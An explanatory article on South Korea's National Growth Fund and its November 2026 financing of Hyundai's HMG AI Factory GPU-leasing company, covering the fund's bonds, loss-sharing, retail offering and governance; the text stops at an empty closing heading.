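# South Korea's National Growth Fund and its November 2026 financing of Hyundai's AI computing

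## What was approved in November 2026

The National Growth Fund is a South Korean government programme that puts public and private money into industries the government regards as strategic, such as AI, semiconductors, batteries and robotics. It began in December 2025 with a plan to supply 150 trillion won over five years. Some English-language reports call it the Public Growth Fund. On 26 November 2026 the fund's management committee approved 4.3 trillion won ($3.21 billion) in financing for five projects. About half is for HMG AI Factory, a company that Hyundai Motor Group set up to buy about 20,000 AI chips and lease them to Hyundai Motor, Kia and other firms in the group. The rest is for an airline, a maker of circuit-board material, a fuel-cell company and a small video-game developer.

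The Financial Services Commission (FSC), the country's financial regulator, also runs the fund's policy and announced the approvals on Sunday 29 November. The money passes through the Korea Development Bank (KDB), a state-owned bank that lends in support of the government's economic plans. KDB manages the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund, the public half of the programme, and sells bonds to finance it. The private half is supposed to come from banks and investors who join the same deals. At launch, the programme totalled 150 trillion won, including 75 trillion won of public money, according to the FSC's *National Growth Fund Launched to Propel Reinvigoration of Korean Economy* (2025). In July 2026, the FSC told the president that the five-year total would rise to 200 trillion won, as 강 (2026) reported in *국민성장펀드 200조로 늘려 매년 10조씩 더…우주항공 등도 지원*.

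The Hyundai approval had been in preparation for most of the year. In February President Lee Jae Myung and Hyundai's chairman, Euisun Chung, attended the signing of a memorandum on the group's plan to invest 9 trillion won at Saemangeum, an industrial zone on reclaimed land in the south-west. Hyundai signed a second memorandum on 6 April, this time with the state's policy lenders. Lee Eog-weon, chairman of the Financial Services Commission (FSC), spoke at the event of a "one-team spirit" between companies and those lenders, according to the commission's *FSC Chairman delivers congratulatory remarks at MOU signing* (2026). Eight days later the commission put Saemangeum on its list of "megaprojects", the fields and sites that the government wants the fund to favour. After these steps, a refusal in November would have been a surprise. The committee had also approved all 30 investment items that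 had come before it by the time of parliament's audit in October, as 박 (2026) reported in *국민성장펀드 투자심의 공정성 논란···이억원 "자금 운용 더 신경 쓸 것*.

### The five projects

The amounts below are from the FSC's announcement, as reported in *국민성장펀드, 현대차·대한항공 첨단사업 지원⋯총 4.3조 승인* (도, 2026) on the news site iNews24. The last column shows how much comes from the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund, where a report gives that amount separately.

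| Recipient | Purpose | Form of finance | Amount (billion won) | Public part (billion won) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMG AI Factory | Buy about 20,000 GPUs and lease them to Hyundai group firms | Equity and low-interest loans | 2,204.1 | 1,216 |
| Korean Air | Build an aviation research centre in Bucheon and enlarge a drone factory in Busan | Loans | 1,100 | No split given |
| Doosan | Expand production of copper-clad laminate, a circuit-board material, and build a research centre | Loans | 530 | No split given |
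| HD Hydrogen | Prepare mass production of hydrogen fuel cells | Equity | 400 | 200 |
| NX3 Games | Follow-on investment in a small game developer | Equity, through a project fund | 95 | No split given |
| Total | | | 4,329.1 | At least 1,416 |

Most of these purposes are ordinary industrial ones, such as a factory, a production line or a laboratory. Hyundai's is the exception because the money buys chips that will be rented out.

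### What the chips do

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip with thousands of small processors that do the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw computer graphics, where every dot on the screen needs much the same calculation. GPUs also suit AI because today's AI models are very large collections of numbers, and using a model means multiplying and adding those numbers over and over. An ordinary processor can do this too, but it does far fewer of these calculations at once.

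Companies need the chips at two stages. The first is training, when the developer sets the model's numbers. To train a model to steer a car, for example, the developer feeds it recordings of driving, compares its steering with what a good driver did, and shifts each number slightly to reduce the error. The developer repeats this a huge number of times with more recordings. For a large model, this can occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks, and because the chips have to exchange results constantly, they need to sit close together and share fast connections. That is a large part of why companies build data centres for the purpose.

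Running a finished model doesn't change the numbers set in training. The model takes in new data, such as the current images from a car's cameras, and produces an output. Each run costs almost nothing compared with training, but a model in constant use runs millions of times, so running it can eventually cost more than training it. Hyundai's firms intend to use the chips at Saemangeum to both train and run models for autonomous driving and robotics, according to Choi (2026), in *Korea backs Hyundai AI project in W4.3tr growth fund approvals*.

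### Equity, loans and a company with one purpose

The fund supports companies mainly through loans and equity purchases, which expose the public to different risks. A borrower must repay a loan with interest on a fixed schedule, however its business performs. When the fund buys equity, it becomes a part-owner. The company doesn't owe ordinary owners repayment. They receive whatever is left after it has paid its lenders, which may be a great deal or nothing.

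HMG AI Factory is financed with almost exactly 20% equity and 80% loans, and the public fund is both a part-owner and a lender. The owners' equity absorbs losses before the lenders do. Suppose a company buys equipment for 100, using 20 from its owners and 80 from lenders, and later has to close and sell everything. Ignoring interest, if the equipment sells for 90, the lenders get their 80 back and the owners get 10, half of what they put in. If it sells for 70, the owners lose everything and the lenders are 10 short. If it sells for 150, the lenders still get only their 80 and the owners keep 70. The size of the equity share matters a lot to lenders when the equipment loses value quickly, as computer chips tend to.

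Some deals give the investor equity with some of the protection of a loan. HD Hydrogen, for example, will issue redeemable convertible preferred shares. The investor can convert these into ordinary shares or, under certain conditions, ask for repayment.

The fund also deliberately lends at rates below what the borrower would pay a commercial lender. Describing these loans as "public money" can be misleading, because if the fund lends 1 trillion won and the borrower repays it all, taxpayers have given up some interest and carried the risk of default, but they have not spent 1 trillion won. For example, a discount of one percentage point would save the borrower 10 billion won a year while the full 1 trillion won is outstanding. Equity investments carry no promise of repayment, and the whole stake is at risk from the first day.

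HMG AI Factory is a special purpose company, meaning it exists for one project and has its own assets and debts. Its assets are chips, and its income is rent from Hyundai's firms. The arrangement lets several investors share in the project without buying into the whole of Hyundai. It also limits each investor's losses if the project fails. Unless Hyundai has guaranteed the debts, lenders can claim the company's chips and rents but not Hyundai's car factories.

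The fund had used the same structure before. Digital Today's *national ai computing centre to get public growth fund investment* describes a planned data centre in Haenam, South Jeolla Province, with 15,000 AI chips and a total cost of about 2.5 trillion won. It is to be owned by a special purpose company with 400 billion won of equity. Private investors supply 284 billion of that, and the state budget supplies 80 billion through KDB. The Advanced Strategic Industry Fund and a related fund at IBK, another policy bank, supply 18 billion each. The public fund's own stake is therefore under 5% of the equity, compared with 49% at HMG AI Factory.

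### How much of the 4.3 trillion won is public

Only part of the 4.3 trillion won in financing for five companies comes from the government. This is clearest in the largest deal, where the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund supplies 216 billion won of HMG AI Factory's equity and 1 trillion won of its loans, for a total of 1.216 trillion won, or 55% of the package. Private lenders and Hyundai's own firms supply the other 988 billion won, of which about 225 billion won is Hyundai's money.

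The public fund and private investors each put 200 billion won into HD Hydrogen, according to Lee (2026), in *HD Hydrogen secures $301 mil. for expansion from National Growth Fund*. For Korean Air, Doosan and NX3 Games, 도 gives only totals. Aviation Week's *South Korea Backs Korean Air’s Uncrewed Aircraft Expansion Plans* attributes the airline's whole loan, about $830 million, to South Korea, but that is weak evidence that no private bank is involved, since headlines describe the Hyundai package the same way.

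These figures put the public share of the total between a third and 73%. The known public money comes to 1.416 trillion won, and it comes to 3.14 trillion if all the money for the other three companies is also public.

The true figure is probably in the upper part of that range. If private lenders take the same share of the Korean Air and Doosan loans as they take of Hyundai's, about 43%, the public total is about 2.3 trillion won, a little over half, even with nothing counted for NX3. Private lenders may take less than that, because in the committee's August round the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund provided all of a 560 billion won loan to the chip-testing company Doosan Tesna (도, 2026, *국민성장펀드, 원익로보틱스 1500억 지분투자…피지컬AI 키운다*). Still, this is an inference from one earlier loan, and the fund is sharing Hyundai's loan with private lenders.

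The FSC's August and November totals do not measure the same thing. In August it announced 1.19 trillion won for seven projects. That is exactly the sum of the fund's own contributions, so it excludes the 370 billion won that private investors were to put into two of the companies. The November total includes both private money and Hyundai's equity. Under the August method, the Hyundai entry would have been 1.2 trillion won instead of 2.2 trillion. Comparing the two totals directly therefore overstates how much more the government committed in November.

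### Approval and payment

The committee's vote permits the financing, but the money will be paid out later, in some cases years later. HD Hydrogen has to issue its new shares before investors pay for them, and HMG AI Factory has yet to buy its chips. Lenders to a factory project usually release a loan in stages, as bills from the builder and suppliers fall due, and some of these projects will take several years to build.

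The November round brought the fund's total approvals since its launch to 28.3 trillion won, according to the FSC. That was 94.3% of the 30 trillion won target for 2026, which the commission expected to pass by the end of the year. The total passed the target within days and was above 32 trillion won by 2 December, according to 박 (2026), *국민성장펀드에 7.2조원 뭉칫돈···첨단산업 모험자본 공급 본격화*.

Part of that total has not yet been assigned to any company. The fund also places money with private managers who run blind funds, in which investors commit their money before the manager chooses the companies. By early December, managers had raised 7.2 trillion won for 17 such funds. According to 이데일리's *국민성장펀드 정책성펀드, 7.2조 규모로 조기 결성* (2026), the committee does not vote on these managers' investments, and only some of the funds had begun to invest. NX3 Games also receives its money through a fund, but the committee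 approved that investment by name.

The best guide to actual payments is an estimate from August, which KDB made because it needed the government's guarantee for bonds it planned to sell in 2027. *국민성장펀드, 내년 13.5조 집행…첨단산업 투자 본궤도* (류, 2026) reported that projects approved in either 2026 or 2027 would require 13.5 trillion won in cash during 2027. That is less than half of the approvals target for 2026 alone. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, since the bonds raise only public money while the approvals include private money, and some projects will have drawn cash before 2027. But even with a generous allowance for both differences, a good part of what the committee approved in 2026 will still be unpaid at the end of 2027.

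## How the fund raises money, chooses projects and absorbs losses

### From chip loans to a national fund

The National Growth Fund grew out of a 2024 government programme under which KDB would lend semiconductor companies 17 trillion won over three years, at the lowest rates on the market. In The Asia Business Daily's *From Low-Interest Semiconductor Loans to a 150 Trillion Won Fund*, Kim Ki-tae, the FSC official who designed the programme and later worked on the fund, says some people wanted direct subsidies, but the state could not afford large ones. Low-interest loans cut companies' financing costs for relatively little public spending, and Kim considers them more effective than subsidies.

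That is the designer's own verdict, but the point about spending is simple. A government can borrow more cheaply than almost any company because lenders expect it to repay. If it lends to a chipmaker at its own rate, the company saves on interest and the budget shows hardly any cost, but the state still bears the risk that the company defaults.

The chip scheme was small and consisted mainly of loans. In March 2025 the government proposed a separate fund at KDB that could also buy shares. The fund would supply up to 50 trillion won over five years and operate for 20 years, according to the Seoul law firm BKL's summary, *South Korean Government Announces 「Plan to Establish High-Tech Strategic Industry Fund」* (2025). The governing and opposition parties agreed that high-tech industries needed state support. A new administration took office in June and enlarged the plan. The Financial Services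 Commission's *Government Plans to Set Up National Growth Fund Worth KRW150 Trillion* (2025) describes a public fund of 75 trillion won and 75 trillion from private investors.

The fund's legal basis is an amendment to the Korea Development Bank Act, which the government promulgated on 9 September 2025. The amendment created the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund, which opened three months later. The National Assembly also passed a motion allowing the government to guarantee the fund's bonds. The 150 trillion won total was always a target, because banks and pension funds take part voluntarily and the government could commit only its own half.

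To reach the later target of 200 trillion won, the fund is to supply 40 trillion won a year from 2027 instead of 30 trillion, as 박 and 김 (2026), in *국민성장펀드 50조 늘려 200조… 우주항공 등 미래전략산업도 지원 [주요 부처 업무보고]* reported. But 30 trillion in 2026 and 40 trillion in each of the next four years make only 190 trillion, so the fund would have to exceed its annual targets by 10 trillion in total. By early December 2026, it was about 2 trillion ahead. If the public and private halves stay equal, KDB will also need to raise 100 trillion won instead of 75 trillion.

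### Bonds with a government guarantee

KDB raises the public half by selling bonds. The government guarantees them, so it must pay the interest and principal if the fund cannot. Buyers therefore have little reason to study the projects and will accept a low interest rate, whether the money goes to an established chip plant or an untested start-up.

The guarantee needs the National Assembly's consent. For the bonds planned for 2027, KDB estimated how much it would have to borrow, and the FSC adopted an opinion on the request on 12 August 2026. KDB then applies to the finance ministry, and the request goes on to the cabinet and the National Assembly. 류 put the maximum for these bonds at 18 trillion won, with principal and interest guaranteed and repayment up to 19 years after issue. Three-quarters of the money is for project payments expected in 2027, while 2.8 trillion won would repay earlier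 bonds and 1.6 trillion won would be a reserve in case the fund runs short of cash.

The fund opened only in December 2025, so the old bonds that the 2.8 trillion won is meant to repay must run for about two years or less. Many of the projects will take far longer to return the money, so the fund has to sell new bonds to repay the old ones. The risk is that interest rates will have risen in the meantime. The fund would then pay more to borrow, while companies with fixed-rate loans would still pay the low rate they agreed at the start.

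Even if interest rates hold steady, the fund can't count on its investments to cover the interest on the bonds. It lends at roughly the government's own borrowing rate, which leaves almost no margin, and a stake in a young company may pay nothing for years. Under the September 2025 plan, KDB therefore contributes enough of its own money to cover the bond interest. At a 3% rate, 75 trillion won of bonds would cost 2.25 trillion won a year, though interest from borrowers would offset part of this. The state owns KDB, so its contribution is also public money, even though it doesn't come from that year's budget.

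The bonds don't count as national debt because the government only guarantees them. Such debt is a "contingent liability", which can become the government's own if the borrower defaults. The Asia Business Daily's *$200 Billion U.S. Investment Fund... Impact on the Bond Market* explains this rule for another set of guaranteed bonds, which are to finance investment in the United States. The newspaper cited a projection that guaranteed debt could exceed 100 trillion won by the end of 2029 if sales of those bonds reach $5 billion a year.

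This treatment is defensible for loans that companies repay, but it makes the programme look cheap. The 2026 budget records a plan to supply 30 trillion won that year as 1 trillion won of spending.

### Bringing in private money

The other half is supposed to come from banks, pension funds and other investors, including individuals. Five major financial groups signed a cooperation agreement with KDB in November 2025 (Financial Services Commission, *FSC Chairman attends MOU signing and signboard unveiling event*, 2025). An agreement to cooperate doesn't oblige a bank to fund any particular project. The government has changed two sets of rules to make participation more attractive.

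One rule change lets banks hold less capital against investments in qualifying policy funds. Regulators require banks to finance part of their assets with shareholders' money, which can absorb losses, and they require more for riskier assets. The FSC cut the "risk weight" on these investments from 400% to 100%. Suppose a bank must hold capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets. A 100 billion won investment used to count as 400 billion won and require 32 billion won of capital. It now counts as 100 billion won and requires 8 billion won.

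The change doesn't make the companies in those funds any safer. The change is easier to justify where the government has agreed to absorb the first losses, because that makes the bank's own investment less risky.

Under the other change, regulators will not sanction banks over investments and loans connected with the fund unless there was intent or gross negligence, according to Financial News' *Liability Exemptions Granted to Financial Firms* (2026). Korean banks have traditionally preferred loans secured on property, and a banker who fears an investigation after every failure will probably go on making them. The exemption removes that fear, but it also removes one reason to turn down a weak project that the government favours.

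Some of the outside money comes from public funds, which can invest their reserves through a shared pension investment pool. Yang (2026), in *Pension fund raises 110 billion won in first week, targeting innovation growth*, reported that a product in this pool called Pension Fund National Growth No. 1 raised 110 billion won in its first week. Its investors included the National Sports Promotion Fund and the Trade Insurance Fund. If the government counts such money towards the second 75 trillion won, part of the "private" half will come from public institutions.

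### The four channels

The September 2025 plan listed four ways to supply the money. By the December launch, the Financial Services Commission had set a five-year amount for each. The 2026 figures come from The Asia Business Daily's *2026 Management Plan Announced* (2025).

| Channel | What the money does | Five-year plan (trillion won) | 2026 plan (trillion won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct equity | Buys shares in a company or a new joint venture | 15 | 3 |
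| Indirect equity | Goes to professional managers, who choose companies | 35 | 7 |
| Infrastructure | Finances data centres, power plants and industrial sites | 50 | 10 |
| Low-interest loans | Pays for factories, equipment and research | 50 | 10 |
| Total | | 150 | 30 |

In September the FSC said the fund would invest more than it lent. With these amounts, that is true only if a good part of the infrastructure money is investment, because the two equity channels make up just a third of the total. Under the July 2026 expansion, direct equity is to rise from 3 trillion to 5 trillion won a year, or from 10% to 12.5% of the annual total.

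Kim presents **direct equity** as the fund's main break with the past. In South Korea's earlier policy funds, the government and KDB supplied part of the money and private managers raised the rest. The managers wanted quick, safe returns and divided the money into investments averaging 5 or 6 billion won, which is too little to build a factory. The National Growth Fund can choose a company itself and invest several hundred billion won in it.

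KDB and the big financial groups find most of the fund's investment candidates, and they tend to judge companies more by their accounts and collateral than by their technology. The Financial Services Commission (FSC) acknowledged this problem in April 2026 in *High-tech Industry Investment Worth KRW50 Trillion-plus Planned for Five Years*. It proposed a joint body with venture capital and private equity firms to look for promising companies without a strong financial record.

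With **indirect equity**, private managers choose the investments, as in the older model. The FSC plans about 20 types of fund, including some that finance growing companies shortly before or after they list on the stock market and others that support mergers. A regional fund is to receive at least 200 billion won a year and invest at least 60% of its money in regional businesses. In 2026, the blind funds raised 89% more than the year's target, according to 박.

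The most unusual of these is for technologies that take a decade or more to reach the market. 박 (2026), in *8800억원 초장기 기술펀드 '시동'···한화투자증권 등 7곳 낙점*, reported that the FSC and KDB had chosen seven managers for an 880 billion won programme that can stay invested for up to 16 years. Because few private investors will wait that long, the 2026 plan had the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund supply 75% of the money.

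**Infrastructure** money can go into a project as equity or as a loan. When the FSC published the 2026 plan, the requests on file included a plant to reuse wastewater from a chip factory, a district energy system for a cluster of chipmakers, and floating solar panels to power the national AI computing centre.

**Low-interest loans** directly succeed the chip scheme. The FSC first described the rate as about 2%, and the 2026 plan put it at 2% to 3%, in line with government bonds. Private banks may join the larger loans, but the state doesn't guarantee the banks' own borrowing, so their share of a loan may carry a higher rate than the fund's.

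At least 40% of the total across the four channels, or 60 trillion won of the original 150 trillion, is meant for places outside the Seoul metropolitan area. Kim called this "a very challenging task", because most advanced industry is in and around the capital. A large project at Saemangeum, which is outside that area, helps the fund meet the target.

The fund began with 12 eligible industries, including AI, semiconductors, batteries, robotics, hydrogen and defence. The government intends to add aerospace and quantum technology in 2027. Both need a lot of money early and may earn nothing for years, so adding them is likely to make the fund's investments riskier on average.

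### Who loses first

The 1 trillion won from the 2026 budget takes a subordinated position in the funds and projects that receive it, which means it absorbs losses before other investors lose anything. The government hopes this protection will persuade private investors to join deals they would otherwise refuse.

One trillion won is about 3% of the 30 trillion won planned for the year, so it can't protect everyone, and the government has to decide where to put it. The original division put 150 billion won into direct investment and 400 billion into infrastructure and lending, according to Herald Business' *Second 600 billion-won tranche of National Growth Fund set for Q3*. That leaves 450 billion, presumably for indirect investment. The protection will be thinner in 2027. The government's budget proposal again contains about 1 trillion won, against a target of 40 trillion, according to 이데일리's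 *국민성장펀드 연 40조로 확대…미래산업에 돈줄 튼다* (2026).

The fund for individual investors shows most clearly how the protection works. Members of the public put in 600 billion won, and the government adds 120 billion from the budget as subordinated money, which absorbs losses first. The government's contribution equals 20% of the public's, or 16.7% of the 720 billion won total. The table shows how two losses would be divided, ignoring fees and the managers' small stakes.

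| | Whole fund (billion won) | Government (billion won) | Individual investors (billion won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 720 | 120 | 600 |
| After a 10% loss | 648 | 48 | 600 |
| After a 30% loss | 504 | 0 | 504 |

The government would bear all of a 10% loss, which is 72 billion won. A 30% loss, or 216 billion won, would use up the government's 120 billion won, and individuals would lose the remaining 96 billion won, or 16% of their money. Without the government's contribution, they would lose 30%.

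The protection runs out when the whole fund has lost 16.7%. This makes the headline of Financial News' *Even with a 20% Loss, Principal Is Guaranteed* (2026) misleading. It is correct if "20%" means 20% of the public's 600 billion won, because the government's 120 billion won would cover that loss. But if the whole fund falls by 20%, it loses 144 billion won, and individuals lose the 24 billion won that the government's money doesn't cover. Nobody guarantees their principal as the government guarantees KDB's bonds.

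The example also treats the 720 billion won as one pool, although ten managers invest it separately. If the government's money protects each manager's portfolio separately, heavy losses in one portfolio could cost the public money even when the total loss is below 16.7%.

Other parts of the programme use different proportions. The 2026 plan allowed a government first-loss share of up to 40% in the long-term technology fund, where failures are more likely. Under the FSC's April plan, the public investment in other high-risk or slow projects is subordinated, meaning it absorbs losses before private money does. A private investor in these projects could recover its full investment while the public side loses heavily.

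Taxpayers therefore bear the first losses in the deals that budget money supports. The government would also have to pay bondholders if losses on the bond-financed investments became so large that the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund could not repay its own bonds. This would cost taxpayers far more, but it is much less likely because the fund spreads its money over many companies and KDB backs the interest payments.

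### The fund for individual investors

The government wanted ordinary savers to share in any profits. The first public offering, in May 2026, sold out in five days. On 12 June, FSC chairman Lee Eog-weon announced a second offering of the same size at a meeting with fund operators (Financial Services Commission, *FSC Chairman holds meeting with public participatory growth fund operators*, 2026). This offering went on sale on 30 September.

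Savers buy into one of three funds, run by Mirae Asset, Samsung and KB. All three invest in the same ten smaller funds and earn the same return. In the second offering, at least 30% of the total must go into new securities of unlisted companies or of technology companies on KOSDAQ, South Korea's market for younger firms. No more than 10% may go into companies on the main stock exchange. These terms appear in *'7200억' 2차 국민성장펀드 30일 출시⋯최대 1800만원 소득공제* (도, 2026).

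The managers of the ten smaller funds must supply at least 1% of their fund's capital themselves, also in a subordinated position. They can earn a performance fee if the cumulative return passes 30% over five years. A 1% stake does fairly little to discourage big gambles, since the manager risks little and may gain a large fee. The government has tried to strengthen the incentive to invest carefully by promising successful managers preference when it awards later funds.

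Savers cannot withdraw for five years, but they get tax relief in return. They can deduct up to 18 million won from taxable income, and they pay a separate 9.9% tax on dividends for five years. The relief costs the state money on top of the 120 billion won, and it favours people with higher incomes. The maximum deduction saves 2.7 million won for someone taxed at 15%, but 6.3 million won for someone taxed at 35%.

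That fits poorly with the purpose President Lee gave the fund in May, when he said he hoped it might help, "even modestly", to narrow the wealth gap. The FSC responded by reserving half of the second offering for people who earn up to 50 million won a year. This gives them a better chance of buying in, but people with no savings to lock away for five years still gain nothing.

The two offerings were to raise 1.2 trillion won, under 2% of the private half of the original programme, but together they use 240 billion won, or 24%, of the government's first-loss money for the year, assuming that both draw on the same 2026 budget. For the second offering, the government took 80 billion won of first-loss money from infrastructure and lending and 40 billion from direct investment, reducing the amount reserved for direct investment by more than a quarter.

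### The megaproject lists

By the end of November 2025, the government had received more than 100 funding requests totaling 153 trillion won, about five times the amount planned for the fund's first year, 2026. It uses lists of megaprojects to set priorities.

The first list, from December 2025, contained seven, including semiconductors, data centres and offshore wind. These were mostly large investments in industries where South Korea was already strong or wanted more capacity. The second list followed on 14 April 2026, with six:

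- new biotechnology and vaccines
- factories for OLED displays
- future mobility and defence, including unmanned aircraft
- "sovereign AI", meaning AI models and data centres under domestic control
- energy infrastructure
- the Saemangeum development, covering robotics, hydrogen, AI and energy

The government chose the second list mainly for "potential to generate tangible results", according to Financial News' *National Growth Fund’s Second Round* (2026). In biotechnology, for example, it favoured companies whose drugs were in the last stage of clinical trials. It planned to put around 10 trillion won into the six on the list, starting as early as May.

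Saemangeum is the only place on the second list. The other five entries are fields in which various companies can apply, but the project at Saemangeum was Hyundai's. Financial News reported at the time that the fund was expected to support Hyundai's 9 trillion won plan with direct investment or loans, and seven months later the fund provided both. Being on the list does not mean a project is approved, and each part of the plan still needs its own decision.

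A place on the list can bring help besides money. The September 2025 plan provided for a group of vice-ministers to deal with a project's problems with regulation, tax and staffing. Being on the list can also exempt a company from the fund's lending limits.

### The committees

Three committees take part in the process, but only two decide on investments. The third, a strategy committee of experts from government and the private sector, advises on the fund's general direction. The FSC announced the second list of megaprojects at one of the strategy committee's meetings. The chairmen of the drug maker Celltrion and the financial group Mirae Asset took part in the ceremony at the committee's first meeting in December 2025.

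An investment deliberation committee reviews each application before it goes to the fund management deliberation committee, which held the November vote. A secretariat at KDB handles administration. The FSC has its own team for the fund, with officials on loan from ten ministries. A meeting of ministers under the deputy prime minister coordinates policy.

In March 2025, the government originally proposed a management committee of seven members. A National Assembly committee would recommend two, and the finance minister, the industry minister, the FSC chairman and the head of the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry would recommend one each. The chairman of KDB would nominate the seventh from the bank's staff.

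Under that plan, ministers, the financial regulator and the state bank would choose four of the seven committee members, a majority. The proposal dates from when the fund was smaller, at 50 trillion won, and the final arrangement may differ. If it is similar, the committee provides a check by people with some outside knowledge, but it isn't independent of the government whose priorities it judges.

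The public learns the outcome of a vote but little about the reasons for it. The November announcement, as 도 reported it, names each company, describes the project and gives the amount and form of finance. For Hyundai, it also separates the fund's money from the other investors' money. That account omits interest rates, repayment dates, the return the fund expects and how the members voted. An outsider can therefore tell how much the fund is risking on a project, but not whether the terms fairly compensate it for the risk.

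Savers in the individual investors' fund get more information in some respects. The fund's managers must publish its returns and ten largest holdings, and the FSC has said it will also publish each smaller fund's return.

In July 2026 the FSC promised to make the fund's decisions as objective and transparent as those of the National Pension Service, the country's public pension fund. It planned to set up two more committees in September, one to manage risk and the other to monitor investments after approval. The second would fill a gap, because investments are approved on the basis of forecasts, and someone has to check later whether the company builds the factory and uses it as promised.

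### The lending limits

The fund's detailed rules define what it can support and how much it can lend. They cover 90 technologies in 12 fields, some with precise thresholds. For example, memory chips qualify if they are made with a 16-nanometre process or finer, and one type of battery material must contain more than 80% nickel. These thresholds make it harder for a company to pass off ordinary production as advanced technology, but they will need regular revision because a process that is advanced today may be standard within a few years.

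The rules originally capped lending and guarantees to each company at 10 trillion won in total and 2 trillion won in any one year. The cap limits how much of the money a few companies can take, though five borrowers at the maximum would still use up the entire 50 trillion won loan channel. In March 2026 the government and KDB added an exception for megaprojects (류, 2026, *150조 국민성장펀드, D램 등 '메가 프로젝트' 한도 빗장 풀었다*). The fund can now disregard the cap for these projects, or set a different one after a separate review.

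Ryu connected the change with the plans of Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, the two big memory-chip makers. Their factories cost so much that a limit of 2 trillion won a year would cover only a small part, which is a practical argument for the exception. But the companies most likely to need it also have the best access to other lenders, and the government decides which projects count as megaprojects.

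The fund's share of each project is also limited. It normally supplies 50% to 60% of the money when private lenders join, and up to 90% of the total cost when it acts alone on a project with a strong policy purpose. An industry source quoted by 류 welcomed the prospect of building a plant with the company's own capital covering only 10% of the cost. If that company failed and the fund had to sell the plant, a fall of just over 10% in the plant's value could leave the loan without full cover.

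Hyundai's loan needed none of these exceptions. The fund's 1 trillion won is half the ordinary annual limit for one company and 57% of what HMG AI Factory is borrowing, which is within the normal range for a loan shared with private lenders.

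## How the Hyundai financing package works

HMG AI Factory will raise 2.2041 trillion won from Hyundai affiliates, the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund and private lenders, according to a report on the FSC's announcement.

| Source | Equity (billion won) | Loans (billion won) | Total (billion won) | Share of package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai affiliates | 224.8 | 0 | 224.8 | 10.2% |
| Advanced Strategic Industry Fund | 216.0 | 1,000.0 | 1,216.0 | 55.2% |
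| Private lenders | 0 | 763.3 | 763.3 | 34.6% |
| Total | 440.8 | 1,763.3 | 2,204.1 | 100% |

If all the company's shares are alike, Hyundai's firms get 51% of it for supplying a tenth of the money, while the public fund gets 49% for supplying more than half. Ownership doesn't match funding because 80% of the package is loans, which carry no ownership.

The fund is therefore the company's largest lender and owns nearly half of it. Owners usually favor more risk than lenders do, because only owners earn more when a risk pays off. Since the fund's loan is nearly five times its equity, its managers have good reason to put repayment of the loan ahead of returns on the equity.

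Hyundai's package relies heavily on debt, but the fund's other large computing project, the national AI computing centre in Haenam, could rely on it slightly more. The plan for that centre was to start with 400 billion won of capital and borrow up to 2 trillion won later, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund Invests 560 Billion Won in 'Sovereign AI' Firm Upstage*. If it borrows the full amount, equity will be about 17% of its financing. Hyundai, by contrast, got approval for its equity and loans at the same time.

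### Who owns HMG AI Factory

Readers can work out the ownership percentages from a disclosure by Hyundai AutoEver, the group's IT services company. *현대오토에버, 새만금 AI 데이터센터 1146억원 투자…GPUaaS 사업 진출* (남, 2026) reported on 30 October that AutoEver is paying 114.608 billion won for 1,146,080 shares, or 26%, of a new joint venture, provisionally named HMG AI Factory, that will provide GPU services at Saemangeum.

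If 114.608 billion won buys 26% of this company, its total equity is 440.8 billion won. The FSC announced exactly that figure a month later, which confirms that this is the company the fund is financing. The match also means that AutoEver's 26% is a share of all the equity, including the public fund's part.

AutoEver is paying 100,000 won a share. If every investor paid that price, the company would issue 4.408 million shares. The fund would hold about 2.16 million of them and Hyundai's firms about 2.25 million, which gives the 49–51 split.

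AutoEver's stake makes up just over half of Hyundai's share. Other affiliates must invest the remaining 110.2 billion won, for 25% of the company. Hyundai Motor, Kia, Hyundai Mobis and Hyundai Engineering & Construction have agreed to invest in the wider data-centre project, but that project has two companies, and the October announcement did not specify how much would go to each.

A 51% holding lets Hyundai win ordinary shareholder votes, but Korean company law requires two-thirds of the votes cast for major changes, such as rewriting a company's articles or selling its whole business. If the fund's shares carry full voting rights, the fund can block those changes.

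### What Hyundai AutoEver does

AutoEver builds and runs computer systems, mostly for its own group. Its revenue rose 17% to 2.1864 trillion won in the first half of 2026, and more than 96% of it came from affiliates, according to 박 (2026) in *현대오토에버, 'IT 서비스' 성장에도···여전한 그룹 의존도 '숙제'*. Revenue from outside customers fell 22%.

Through HMG AI Factory, AutoEver is entering the "GPU as a service" business, in which customers use as much computing as they need without buying the chips. *현대차그룹, 새만금 AI 데이터센터 내년 착공…9조원 투자 속도* (송, 2026) reports that AutoEver is to contribute its software platforms and its experience in managing high-performance computing. By 5 November the new company had completed its registration, with Kwon Hyuk-min, an infrastructure specialist, as chief executive, according to *현대오토에버, 'HMG AI 팩토리' 설립 완료…인프라 전문가 권혁민 대표 선임* (남, 2026).

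AutoEver may earn money from the venture both as a shareholder and as a contractor that runs the equipment for a fee. Only the shareholding is public so far. A fee would matter to the fund because the venture would pay it before any profit reached the owners, and Hyundai's side would collect all of it.

A separate special purpose company will construct the building. Hyundai says it split the project because construction and computing need different expertise and will go faster apart, according to 황 (2026), in *현대차그룹, 새만금 9조 투자 시동···AI 데이터센터부터 짓는다*. The split also makes financial sense. A building can secure a loan of 20 years or more, but chips may be obsolete in five, so lenders to the two companies will want very different repayment schedules.

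### The money arrives in stages

AutoEver will pay for its shares in six instalments between 2026 and the end of 2031, an average of 19 billion won each. Both the timetable and the final stake may change. If the other owners pay on a similar schedule, HMG AI Factory will have only part of its 440.8 billion won of equity for most of that time and will probably buy its chips in batches.

An earlier Hyundai plan also suggests this. In October the group was aiming for more than 10,000 GPUs by 2029 (김, 2026, *현대차 직원 70%가 AI 쓴다…2029년 GPU 1만장 구축*), about half the number in the November approval. The group may have raised its target within weeks, but the 10,000 are more likely an intermediate step. The company also intends to offer GPU services from other sites until the Saemangeum building is ready, so it can buy chips before the building is finished.

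Buying gradually lets later purchases take advantage of equipment that improves every year. It also means a chip bought in 2027 would be about four years old when AutoEver's last instalment falls due.

The order of payments matters to lenders as much as the totals. A company with 20% equity at the end of 2031 could have a much smaller share in 2028 if it draws its loans faster than the owners pay for their shares. Lenders usually prevent this by requiring owners to pay first or in step with the loans. Nobody has announced such a condition here, though it would be surprising if there were none.

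### From chips to rent to repayment

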